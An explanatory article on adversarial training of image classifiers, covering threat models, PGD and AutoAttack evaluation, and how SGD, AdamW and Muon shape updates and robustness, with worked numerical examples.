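# How the choice of optimiser affects the robustness gained from adversarial training

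## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to withstand small, malicious changes to its inputs. Training alternates between an inner attack, which searches for the most damaging change to each image, and an outer optimiser, which adjusts the network's weights so that it classifies the altered image correctly. Researchers have studied the outer optimiser less than the attack, but in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found large, consistent shifts in robustness when they trained the same five networks with three different optimisers.

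The altered images are adversarial examples, inputs that the classifier gets wrong even though they differ only slightly from ones it gets right. The change can be invisible. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made an ImageNet classifier mislabel a photograph by changing each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

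### Threat models

The threat model sets the convention for what counts as a "slight" change. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the threat model as the set of all valid images within some distance ε of the original. ε is the budget, and the choice of distance measure matters as much as the size of ε.

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Each image has 32×32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Three distances are standard:

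- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number. The usual budget is 8/255, so an attacker may move every one of the 3,072 numbers by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length, with a budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, that allows a shift of only about 2.3 levels per number.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, with a budget of 12. An attacker can spend it by flipping twelve numbers from 0 to 1 and leaving the others alone.

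None of these sets contains another. An ℓ∞ attack that uses its full budget everywhere has an ℓ1 size of about 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget, and changing a single input value from one end of its range to the other exceeds the ℓ∞ limit about thirty-fold.

The larger benchmark is ImageNet, whose usual version has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Its images are bigger, so the perturbation budgets differ. A common choice is 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1.

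### The min-max problem and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, Δ the threat model, and L the loss, which is large when the classifier is wrong. E is the average over the data. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses θ to minimise the average of this worst-case loss (the outer minimum). If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no perturbation in Δ can fool the classifier on that image. In practice nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training uses an attack that approximates it.

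The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the image or at a random point near it, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and steps in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the threat model, PGD projects the point back to the nearest allowed one, then repeats. For ℓ∞ the update uses only the sign of each gradient entry:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

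where α is the step size and Π the projection. For ℓ2 the attack rescales the gradient to unit length, and for ℓ1 it moves only the coordinates with the largest gradient entries. A single full-size ℓ∞ step is the older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

To test how reliable such a local search is, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is evidence about typical cases, so isolated worse perturbations that gradients do not find could still exist.

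A badly chosen step size weakens PGD. Croce and Hein introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress after 22%, 41% and 57% of its iterations, and more often after that. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it restarts from the best point found so far.

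In the setup of Yan and colleagues, each training step draws a batch of 128 images and runs ten iterations of APGD on them with the weights frozen. It then computes the loss on the perturbed images and takes the gradient with respect to the weights, with the perturbations frozen. The outer optimiser turns that gradient into a weight update. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a multiple of the gradient, while AdamW and Muon transform it first. The attack needs roughly ten gradient computations for every one that trains the network, which is why adversarial training takes so much more computation than ordinary training.

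### The case with an exact answer

For a linear classifier the inner problem has a closed form. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x. The margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes it by y(w·δ), so the attacker wants w·δ as large as possible in the harmful direction. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is by definition the largest value w·δ can take when δ has size at most 1. With a budget of ε, therefore:

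worst-case margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖\*

The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. Take w = (3, −4), x = (2, 1) and y = +1. The clean margin is 6 − 4 = 2. Give the attacker ε = 0.3 in each norm in turn:

| Threat model | Dual norm of w | Best attack δ | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | (−0.3, 0.3) | 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | (−0.18, 0.24) | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
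| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | (0, 0.3) | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 |

Only the ℓ∞ attack succeeds, because it can change every coordinate at once and the effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues note that with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the attack shifts the weighted sum of the inputs by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. Their logistic regression model had 1.6% error when separating handwritten 3s from 7s, and 99% error under an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.25.

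The example also shows why the outer optimiser can use the gradient at the attacked image. Under ℓ∞, the derivative of the worst-case margin with respect to w is yx − ε·sign(w), which here is (1.7, 1.3). This equals the attacked image x + δ, which is also the gradient of the ordinary margin at that image.

The formula also matters for the choice of optimiser, because it ties robustness to a particular norm of the weights. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis of optimisers on it. The term ε‖w‖\* resembles an ordinary penalty on large weights, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that it sits inside the loss, so its effect fades once the classifier is confidently right, unlike that of a separate penalty. Deep networks have no comparable formula.

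### Several norms at once

Robustness to one threat model carries over poorly to the others. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in different ways and attacked each trained network in all three norms. Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images still classified correctly under attack, and union robustness is the percentage still classified correctly under each of the three attacks.

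| Attacks used in training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| ℓ1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| Worst of all three | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| ℓ∞ or ℓ1, one per batch | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |

Union robustness, the share of images a network classifies correctly under every attack, cannot exceed its lowest score against any single attack. It is often lower, because different attacks defeat different images. The ℓ2-trained network's lowest single-attack score is 25.3%, but its union robustness is only 20.9%.

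Running all three attacks on every batch and training on the worst takes nearly three times as much computation as training on one norm. Alternating between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 takes no more computation than single-norm training and lowers union robustness by less than two points. It can skip ℓ2 because a linear classifier that withstands both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 budget also withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to length 0.62, which covers the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For deep networks this is a conjecture, though the 66.4% in the table is consistent with it. Yan and colleagues use this kind of alternation for their multi-norm runs, labelled ℓ∞ + ℓ1.

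### Why the strength of the attack matters

Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, and a weak attack can fail on images where a stronger one would succeed. Every reported figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein retested 49 published defences and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss but 0.00% under their full test.

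Failures like that often come from vanishing gradients. When a classifier assigns its answer a probability indistinguishable from 1, the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction in which to change the input. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings: APGD on the cross-entropy loss; APGD on a loss unaffected by the scale of the model's scores; FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

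Adversarially trained networks usually lose a few points under AutoAttack instead of collapsing. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, measured a ResNet-18 at 53.58% under ten-step PGD and 48.51% under AutoAttack. A difference of a few points can still distort comparisons between training methods, including optimisers. When they cut the inner attack short during training, the PGD score fell only slightly, to 53.22%, while the AutoAttack score fell to 46.04%.

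Yan and colleagues evaluate mainly with APGD and add an AutoAttack comparison for one architecture. The AutoAttack scores of the three networks compared, one per optimiser, match their default scores to the second decimal, so the comparison probably repeats the same measurement and adds little independent support. Still, the default evaluation was not weak, since the Muon-trained network had 46.71% robust accuracy under it and 49.41% under 100-step PGD.

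### The networks

Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights across the image, so the same weights process every region. The ones discussed here are residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input. PreActResNet-18 is small, with 11.2 million weights by the count of Yan and colleagues. WideResNet-34-10 and WideResNet-34-20 are deeper and much wider, with 48.2 million and 192.9 million weights respectively.

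A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. Its attention layers mix information between any two patches, so it starts with fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network. The versions here are ViT-B, with 85.7 million weights, and ViT-L, with 303.1 million.

### Measuring a weight matrix

Both families keep most of their weights in matrices, and several explanations of why optimisers differ depend on how strongly those matrices stretch their inputs. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It stretches vectors in every other direction by a factor between 1 and 3. The factors 3 and 1, for the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), are the singular values of W.

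The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 3. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, here 4. The two norms are dual, as ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are for vectors. If you multiply W entry by entry with any matrix of spectral norm at most 1 and add up the products, the total is at most the nuclear norm. The identity matrix reaches this bound, with a total of 2 + 2 = 4.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For a linear layer, with both changes measured by Euclidean length, this is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. If that norm is 3, a perturbation of length 0.5 can move the layer's output by at most 1.5. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives a simple upper bound for a whole network, which is the product of the layers' spectral norms. The common ReLU activation,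 which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1, so it doesn't change the product. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, states the same bound for any activation with a constant of 1.

The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far too pessimistic a bound. If a second layer with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) follows W, its spectral norm is also 3, so the bound is 9. But the second layer stretches the direction that W leaves unchanged, and the two layers together multiply every input by only 3. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) pointed out that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist.

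In Yan and colleagues' algorithm, a single line sets the optimiser, which can be SGD, AdamW or Muon. How does changing the optimiser affect robustness when the attack, data and network stay the same?

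## How SGD, Adam and Muon turn a gradient into an update

The gradient gives the outer optimiser one number per weight, which measures how fast the loss on the attacked images changes as that weight changes. SGD, Adam and Muon all move the weights roughly against the gradient, but they differ in how far they move each weight relative to the other weights. Most of these differences can be explained by viewing each optimiser as taking the steepest step downhill under its own definition of step length.

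### Steepest descent under a norm

Let g be the gradient and Δ the change in the weights. For a small change, the loss changes by about g·Δ, the sum of the entry-by-entry products. Without a limit on Δ that number can be as negative as you like, so steepest descent caps the size of the step at the learning rate η:

minimise g·Δ, subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ η

An attacker solves the same problem over pixels to lower a linear classifier's margin, so the earlier worked example also applies to weights. The predicted fall in the loss is the cap on the update's norm times the dual norm of the gradient.

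*An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (Crawshaw, Modi and colleagues, 2025) separates two versions of this idea. In the constrained version above, every step has length η. The regularised version replaces the cap with a penalty of ‖Δ‖²/(2η). Its step points in the same direction, but its length is η times the dual norm of the gradient, so larger gradients produce larger steps.

*Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) uses the regularised version to show that several popular optimisers, with their running averages switched off, are steepest descent under different norms. The three norms that matter here for a weight matrix are the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), the largest absolute entry, and the spectral norm.

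| Norm that measures the update | Steepest direction | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius (Euclidean) | against the gradient itself | SGD |
| Largest entry (ℓ∞) | against the sign of each entry | sign descent, and roughly Adam |
| Spectral | against the gradient with all its singular values set to 1 | Muon |

### Momentum SGD

Write W for a weight matrix and G for its gradient. SGD with momentum keeps a running sum M of past gradients and subtracts a multiple of it:

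M ← μM + G
W ← W − ηM

The momentum coefficient μ is usually 0.9. If the gradient stayed constant, M would grow to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the size of the gradient, so momentum also multiplies the effective learning rate. Without momentum, the update is −ηG, which is regularised steepest descent in the Frobenius norm. Doubling the gradient doubles the step, and if the gradient is ten times stronger in one direction than in another, the weights move ten times further in that direction.

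Training usually includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. SGD implementations commonly add λW to the gradient, where λ is the decay coefficient, so the decay also passes through the momentum sum.

### Sign descent, Adam and AdamW

Sign descent moves every weight by exactly η, up or down, whatever the size of its gradient. It is the trainer's counterpart of the ℓ∞ attack step, which moves every pixel by the same amount. Adam softens the rule with two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. In the notation of Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, with all operations entry by entry:

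M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G
V ← β₂V + (1 − β₂)G²
W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η · M̂ / (√V̂ + c)

The small constant c prevents division by zero. Because the averages M and V start at zero, Adam corrects them at step t to M̂ = M/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and V̂ = V/(1 − β₂ᵗ). Typical values are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The factor (1 − ηλ) applies decoupled weight decay, which distinguishes AdamW from Adam. If the decay were added to the gradient, as in SGD, Adam would also divide it by √V̂, and weights with large gradients would decay less than others.

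Without both averages, M/√V becomes G/|G|, the sign of the gradient. With them, the step size depends on how consistent the gradient is. A weight whose gradient is always 0.01 moves by the full η at each step, and so does one whose gradient is always 10. A weight whose gradient alternates between +1 and −1 barely moves, because M averages out to almost zero while V stays near 1.

Adam can move a weight by more than the learning rate η. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 0.01 for a long time and then jumps to 1. M becomes 0.109 and V about 0.0011, so M/√V is about 3.3 and the weight moves by about 3.3η.

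Crawshaw and colleagues show that Adam is exactly constrained steepest descent if the norm can change at every step. Their norm multiplies each entry by (√V + c)/|M| and takes the largest absolute value. This result is less informative than it seems because the norm depends on M, and any update that moves each weight against the sign of its momentum is steepest descent under some norm built this way. They also show that Adam is regularised steepest descent under a rescaled Euclidean norm. "Roughly ℓ∞" is therefore a fair summary of Adam's behaviour, but these results don't single out ℓ∞.

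SGD and Adam ignore how weights are arranged in a matrix. Shuffling the matrix's entries before an update and restoring their order afterwards would not affect the result of either rule, but it would generally change Muon's update, which depends on that arrangement.

### Muon

Muon, short for MomentUm Orthogonalized by Newton–Schulz, keeps SGD's momentum and changes what happens to it next. Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the perpendicular output directions to which M sends them, and Σ lists the singular values, the stretch along each. Muon discards Σ and moves the weights along

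O = UVᵀ

UVᵀ keeps all the directions present in the momentum and gives each one strength 1. A square matrix whose singular values are all 1 is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them. A rectangular matrix whose singular values are all 1 is called semi-orthogonal. Bernstein and Newhouse show that UVᵀ is the semi-orthogonal matrix closest to M in Frobenius distance.

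It is also the steepest direction under the spectral norm, because its inner product with M equals the nuclear norm of M, the largest value possible for a matrix of spectral norm at most 1. The identity reached the same bound for the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) justifies measuring a step by its spectral norm because this norm limits how much the step can change the layer's output. If the update has spectral norm η, the output for any input x changes by at most η times the length of x. Bernstein and Newhouse use this to bound the loss in the simplest case, a linear model with squared loss. After any change Δ to the weights, the new loss is at most the old loss, plus the first-order change G·Δ, plus a penalty proportional to the square of Δ's spectral norm. The update that minimises this bound is a multiple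 of −UVᵀ. The bound also holds with the Frobenius norm, but it is looser because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. The argument does not extend directly to deep networks, which need a more complex analysis.

An exact singular value decomposition of every weight matrix at every training step would be far too slow. Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. In the version that Yan and colleagues use for adversarial training, one step goes as follows:

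1. Update the momentum: M ← μM + G, where G comes from the attacked images.
2. Scale it: X ← M/‖M‖, using the Frobenius norm. Every singular value of X now lies between 0 and 1.
3. Repeat a fixed small number of times: X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX. This is the Newton–Schulz iteration.
4. Update the weights with decoupled weight decay: W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηX.

The third step works because XXᵀX has the same U and V as X, with each singular value cubed. Each round of the iteration therefore leaves U and V unchanged and replaces each singular value s by 1.5s − 0.5s³. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a post on speeding up Muon, gives the derivation in detail. Values of 0 and 1 stay fixed, and values in between move up towards 1, with small ones growing by a factor of about 1.5 per round. The scaling in the second step is needed because the iteration converges to 1 only for singular values between 0 and √3.

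Muon's scaling also removes the size of the momentum. Ruan and colleagues write the momentum as an average, βM + (1 − β)G, while Yan and colleagues write it as a sum. At β = 0.9, that choice changes SGD's effective learning rate tenfold but makes no difference to Muon. Multiplying every gradient by a thousand would also leave Muon's update unchanged. Muon is therefore a form of constrained steepest descent, and its steps do not shrink by themselves as training converges, so the learning rate has to be reduced. Yan and colleagues cut it to a tenth of its initial value a third of the way through training, and to a hundredth after two thirds.

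Decoupled weight decay fits this design for a similar reason. If λW were added to the gradient, orthogonalisation would discard the size of both. Applied separately, the decay shrinks W by a fraction ηλ each step. Yan and colleagues start with η = 1.0 and λ = 0.0005 on convolutional networks, so the decay initially shrinks each matrix by 0.05% per step.

### One matrix, worked through

Take a momentum matrix M with rows (1.65, 1.35) and (1.35, 1.65). It stretches the direction (1, 1) by 3 and the direction (1, −1) by 0.3, so its singular values are 3 and 0.3. Its Frobenius norm is √(9 + 0.09) = 3.01. Dividing by that and applying the iteration gives:

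| Round | Larger value | Smaller value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| After scaling | 0.995 | 0.100 | 10 : 1 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.149 | 6.7 : 1 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.221 | 4.5 : 1 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 3.1 : 1 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.473 | 2.1 : 1 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.656 | 1.5 : 1 |

Five rounds reduce a 10:1 ratio between two singular values to about 1.5:1, so the result is only approximately orthogonal. Three more rounds would bring the smaller value to 0.998.

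Common implementations get closer in five rounds with a different polynomial. In each round, PyTorch's *Muon* replaces each singular value s by 3.4445s − 4.775s³ + 2.0315s⁵, which makes small values grow about 3.4-fold. On the same matrix, the two singular values end at 0.70 and 0.71. They are almost equal but not close to 1, because this polynomial keeps moving values within a band around 1 instead of converging to it. For example, the smaller value is 1.10 after the fourth round. The simpler iteration cannot overshoot 1, since it maps every number between 0 and 1 to a number between 0 and 1.

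The spectral norm of a Muon update can be well below η, though. A matrix with 512 equal singular values is already a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, so it needs no balancing. But dividing by the Frobenius norm sets every singular value to 1/√512 = 0.044, and five rounds of the simpler iteration raise them only to 0.33, so the update is a third of its nominal size. PyTorch's tuned polynomial would raise them to 0.81. The statement "each Muon update has spectral norm η" is therefore best read as an upper bound for the simpler iteration and an approximation for PyTorch's polynomial.

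### Which update descends fastest

We can use the same matrix, M, to compare the predicted fall in the loss per unit of movement for each optimiser. This is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of M and the update direction, divided by the size of the update. SGD's direction is M itself, sign descent's is a matrix of ones because every entry of M is positive, and exact Muon's is the identity.

| Direction | Its singular values | Gain per unit of largest entry | Gain per unit of Frobenius norm | Gain per unit of spectral norm |
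|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 3 and 0.3 | 5.51 | 3.01 | 3.03 |
| Sign descent | 2 and 0 | 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Muon, exact | 1 and 1 | 3.30 | 2.33 | 3.30 |
| Muon, five rounds | 1 and 0.66 | 3.86 | 2.67 | 3.20 |

Which rule descends fastest depends on the norm used to measure the step, and each rule does best in the norm that defines it. Muon gains 3.30 per unit of spectral norm against SGD's 3.03, and SGD gains 3.01 per unit of Frobenius norm against Muon's 2.33. Five-round Muon falls between exact Muon and SGD on both measures.

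The sign-descent row also shows that evening out the entries of a matrix does not even out its singular values. Sign descent moves all four weights by the same amount, so its update acts only on the direction (1, 1). The update is zero in the direction (1, −1), where M has a small but nonzero singular value.

The rules can differ by more than they do in an example with two singular values. If a matrix has one singular value of 3 and a hundred of 0.3, Muon's gain per unit of spectral norm is 3 + 30 = 33, while SGD's is (9 + 9)/3 = 6. Per unit of Frobenius norm, SGD's gain is still larger, at 4.24 to Muon's 3.28. Muon's advantage under the spectral norm comes from the many weak directions, which it enlarges whether they contain signal or noise.

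Yan and colleagues prove that a Muon step lowers the adversarial loss by an amount that grows with the nuclear norm of the momentum, and they describe this guarantee as structurally larger than SGD's. But their proof assumes that the curvature of the loss is bounded in the Frobenius norm by some constant β. Under that assumption, with exact gradients, no momentum and the best learning rate for each method, SGD's guaranteed decrease is the squared Frobenius norm of G divided by 2β. Muon's is the squared nuclear norm of G divided by 2βr, where r is the number of non-zero singular values of G, and this is never larger than SGD's. For example, if G has singular values 3 and 0.3, the guaranteed decrease is 9.09 for SGD and 5.45 for Muon, in units of 1/(2β).

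The order reverses if we instead assume a curvature bound of the same size in the spectral norm, as in Bernstein and Newhouse's linear model. Muon is then guaranteed 10.89 and SGD 9.18. The theory favours Muon to the extent that the spectral norm describes the network's loss better than the Frobenius norm does, which is an empirical question.

### Which weights Muon updates

Muon needs matrices, but some of a network's weights form vectors. These include the biases, one number added to each output of a layer, and the scales and shifts that a normalisation layer applies to each channel. A vector has only one singular value, its length, so there are no others to balance it against, and orthogonalising would just rescale the vector to length 1.

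Practitioners usually run Muon with a second optimiser. PyTorch restricts Muon to the two-dimensional weights of hidden layers and recommends a standard method such as AdamW for all other parameters, including biases and embeddings. Practitioners often use AdamW for the output layer too, even though its weights form a matrix, mainly because this has worked better for transformers. In non-adversarial training on ImageNet, Zhong and colleagues use AdamW as the second optimiser for a vision transformer and SGD with decoupled weight decay for a ResNet-50.

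Muon works on matrices, so a convolution layer's four-dimensional weight array has to be reshaped first. In the widest layers of PreActResNet-18, the array's shape is 512 × 512 × 3 × 3, for 512 filters that each cover a 3×3 patch across 512 input channels. Flattening the last three dimensions gives a matrix with 512 rows, one per filter, and 4,608 columns. This matrix maps one patch of the input to the 512 outputs at that position. Zhong and colleagues describe this reshaping as standard practice for Muon.

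The spectral norm of the reshaped matrix only limits the response to a single patch. With 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time, each input value appears in up to nine overlapping patches, so the convolution as a whole can stretch its input by up to √9 = 3 times that norm.

Yan and colleagues state their algorithm and theorems for two-dimensional weight blocks, and the algorithm has no reshaping step. Reshaping matters a great deal for convolutional networks, because convolution weights have four dimensions. The example code in PyTorch's documentation assigns only weights with exactly two dimensions to Muon. Applied unchanged to a residual network, it would assign every convolution to AdamW and leave Muon with only the final classification layer, which is usually trained with a different optimiser.

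Implementations also differ in how they scale the update for non-square matrices. For the 512 × 4,608 matrix and the same nominal learning rate, PyTorch's three options multiply the step by:

- 1 under the default, which enlarges the step only when a matrix has more rows than columns;
- 0.33 under a rule that uses the square root of rows over columns without a lower limit;
- 13.6 under a rule meant to match the typical size of AdamW's updates, so that users can reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay.

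Yan and colleagues' algorithm has no such factor. A learning rate that works for one version of Muon can be forty times too large or too small for another.

Crawshaw and colleagues prove that using Muon for the hidden matrices and Adam for the remaining weights is still steepest descent under a single norm over all the weights. That norm is the larger of two quantities. The first is the largest spectral norm among the hidden matrices, and the second is Adam's changing ℓ∞ norm of the remaining weights, multiplied by the ratio of the two learning rates. In their experiments on language models, standard Muon was sensitive to its learning rate. Their regularised variant, whose step size depends on the nuclear norms of the momentum matrices, worked over a much wider range of learning rates.

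### Lion, Scion and the Lion-K family

Other optimisers use the same principle with different norms. One is Lion, which researchers at Google and UCLA found through an automated search over programs (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023). Lion takes the sign of the momentum, so every weight moves by the same amount. It stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two, and it needs a smaller learning rate than Adam because its updates are larger overall.

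Pethick, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs*, put normalised SGD, sign descent and Muon into one template. The "LMO" of the title is a linear minimisation oracle, a routine that takes a gradient and returns the point of a norm ball where the linear approximation of the loss is lowest. That is the constrained problem from the start of this section. Their optimiser, Scion, chooses a norm for each layer and so needs no Adam for the leftover weights:

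- Hidden matrices get the spectral norm, with a factor for their shape.
- The first layer also gets the spectral norm when the inputs are images. For language models, whose inputs are lists of zeros with a single one, Pethick and colleagues prefer to normalise each column.
- The last layer can use the spectral norm, row-by-row normalisation or signs.
- Biases are rescaled to a fixed length.

*Modular Duality in Deep Learning* takes a similar approach, using norms for embedding, linear and convolution layers and a Newton–Schulz iteration for the last two.

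Scion has an unconstrained form, which adds the oracle's output to the weights, and a constrained form, which takes a weighted average of the two. Pethick and colleagues show that adding decoupled weight decay to the unconstrained form gives the constrained form with a rescaled ball. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) interprets weight decay the same way.

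*Muon is a Nuclear Lion King* places Muon in the Lion-K family of optimisers, which apply the update W ← W + η(∇K(M) − λW), where M is a running average of negative gradients and K is a convex function. If K is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, ∇K is the sign function and the rule is Lion. If K is the nuclear norm, ∇K(M) is UVᵀ and the rule is Muon. In both cases K is the dual of the norm that measures the update. This view gives a general theory of what the weight-decay term does, which *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) uses to show that Muon with decoupled weight decay minimises the loss subject to a limit on the spectral norm of each weight matrix.

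## Noisy gradients in adversarial training and ways to bound them

SGD, Adam and Muon all use the average gradient over one batch to estimate the average gradient over the whole training set. The error in this estimate is called gradient noise. Adversarial training produces more of it than ordinary training, and one proposed explanation for the optimiser's effect on robustness is that some update rules pass less of this noise into the weights.

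### How large the noise is

Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, measured two properties of the gradient during training. The gradient norm is the average Euclidean length of the gradient from a single image. The variance is the average squared distance between a single image's gradient and the mean gradient. They trained a ResNet-18, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 (ordinary training) to 10/255, and averaged both quantities over all epochs:

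| Budget (in 255ths) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 4.25 | 5.10 | 6.09 | 7.73 | 10.04 | 14.21 |
| Variance | 118.1 | 118.7 | 121.8 | 141.7 | 185.2 | 253.5 |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the gradient norm in adversarial training is 2.4 times as large as in ordinary training, and the gradient variance is 1.6 times as large. The variance barely changes for budgets up to 4/255, then rises quickly.

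The table also gives some indication of where the noise comes from. In ordinary training, a variance of 118 implies a root-mean-square gradient length of at least 10.9, far above the average of 4.25, so a minority of images or epochs must produce gradients much longer than the rest. In adversarial training at 10/255, the corresponding figures are 15.9 and 14.2, so long gradients are common.

In a separate run, Dabouei and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 75. The gradient norm and variance then fell sharply in ordinary training, but in adversarial training the norm grew and the variance rose steeply. The noise in adversarial training is therefore largest in the phase when the lower learning rate should let the weights settle.

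### Why noise hinders momentum SGD

With SGD, any error in the batch gradient goes straight into the weights. If the gradients of individual images disagree, the average helps some images in the batch and harms others. Theory expresses the cost as a limit on how small the gradient becomes during training. In the form that Zhao, Xie and Li (2020), in *Stochastic Normalized Gradient Descent with Momentum for Large Batch Training*, use for momentum SGD, the average squared length of the true gradient is at most

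2(1−β)·gap/(ηT) + Cησ²/((1−β)²B) + 4C²η²σ²/(1−β)²

Here β is the momentum coefficient, η the learning rate, T the number of steps, B the batch size, σ² the variance and C a limit on the curvature of the loss. The gap is the starting loss minus the lowest possible loss. Longer training shrinks only the first term. The other two grow with the variance, and at β = 0.9 dividing by (1−β)² multiplies both by a hundred. Cutting η tenfold shrinks the second term tenfold and the third a hundredfold, but if the variance rises after the cut, as it does in adversarial training, both terms shrink by less.

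Momentum combines many gradients, but this does not necessarily solve the noise problem. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) analyses a simplified quadratic loss and shows that momentum SGD performs much like plain SGD when batches are small. At the same nominal learning rate, momentum raises the loss at which training stalls by a factor of about 1/(1−β), or ten for β = 0.9.

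These results concern the training loss and do not predict robust accuracy on new images, which noise can even improve. Zhao and colleagues start from the well-known observation that large batches, which give less noisy gradients, often lead to worse test accuracy.

### Where to put the bound

One remedy is to limit how much a single noisy gradient can do. Dabouei and colleagues compare three rules that apply the limit at different points:

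- Batch clipping computes the batch gradient and shortens it if its length exceeds a threshold.
- SNGM, the method of Zhao and colleagues, divides every batch gradient by its length before adding it to the momentum. The momentum can then never be longer than 1/(1−β).
- ENGM, which Dabouei and colleagues introduce, limits the length of each image's gradient before averaging.

In a batch of four images, for a network with two weights, three images might have the gradient (2, 0) and the fourth (0, −30).

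| Rule | Gradient that enters the momentum |
|---|---|
| Plain average | (1.5, −7.5) |
| Batch clipping at length 5 | (0.98, −4.90) |
| SNGM | (0.20, −0.98) |
| ENGM with a limit of 5 | (1.5, −1.25) |

The first three results have the same direction, which the fourth image mostly determines. Only ENGM changes it, giving the three images that agree slightly more influence than the fourth.

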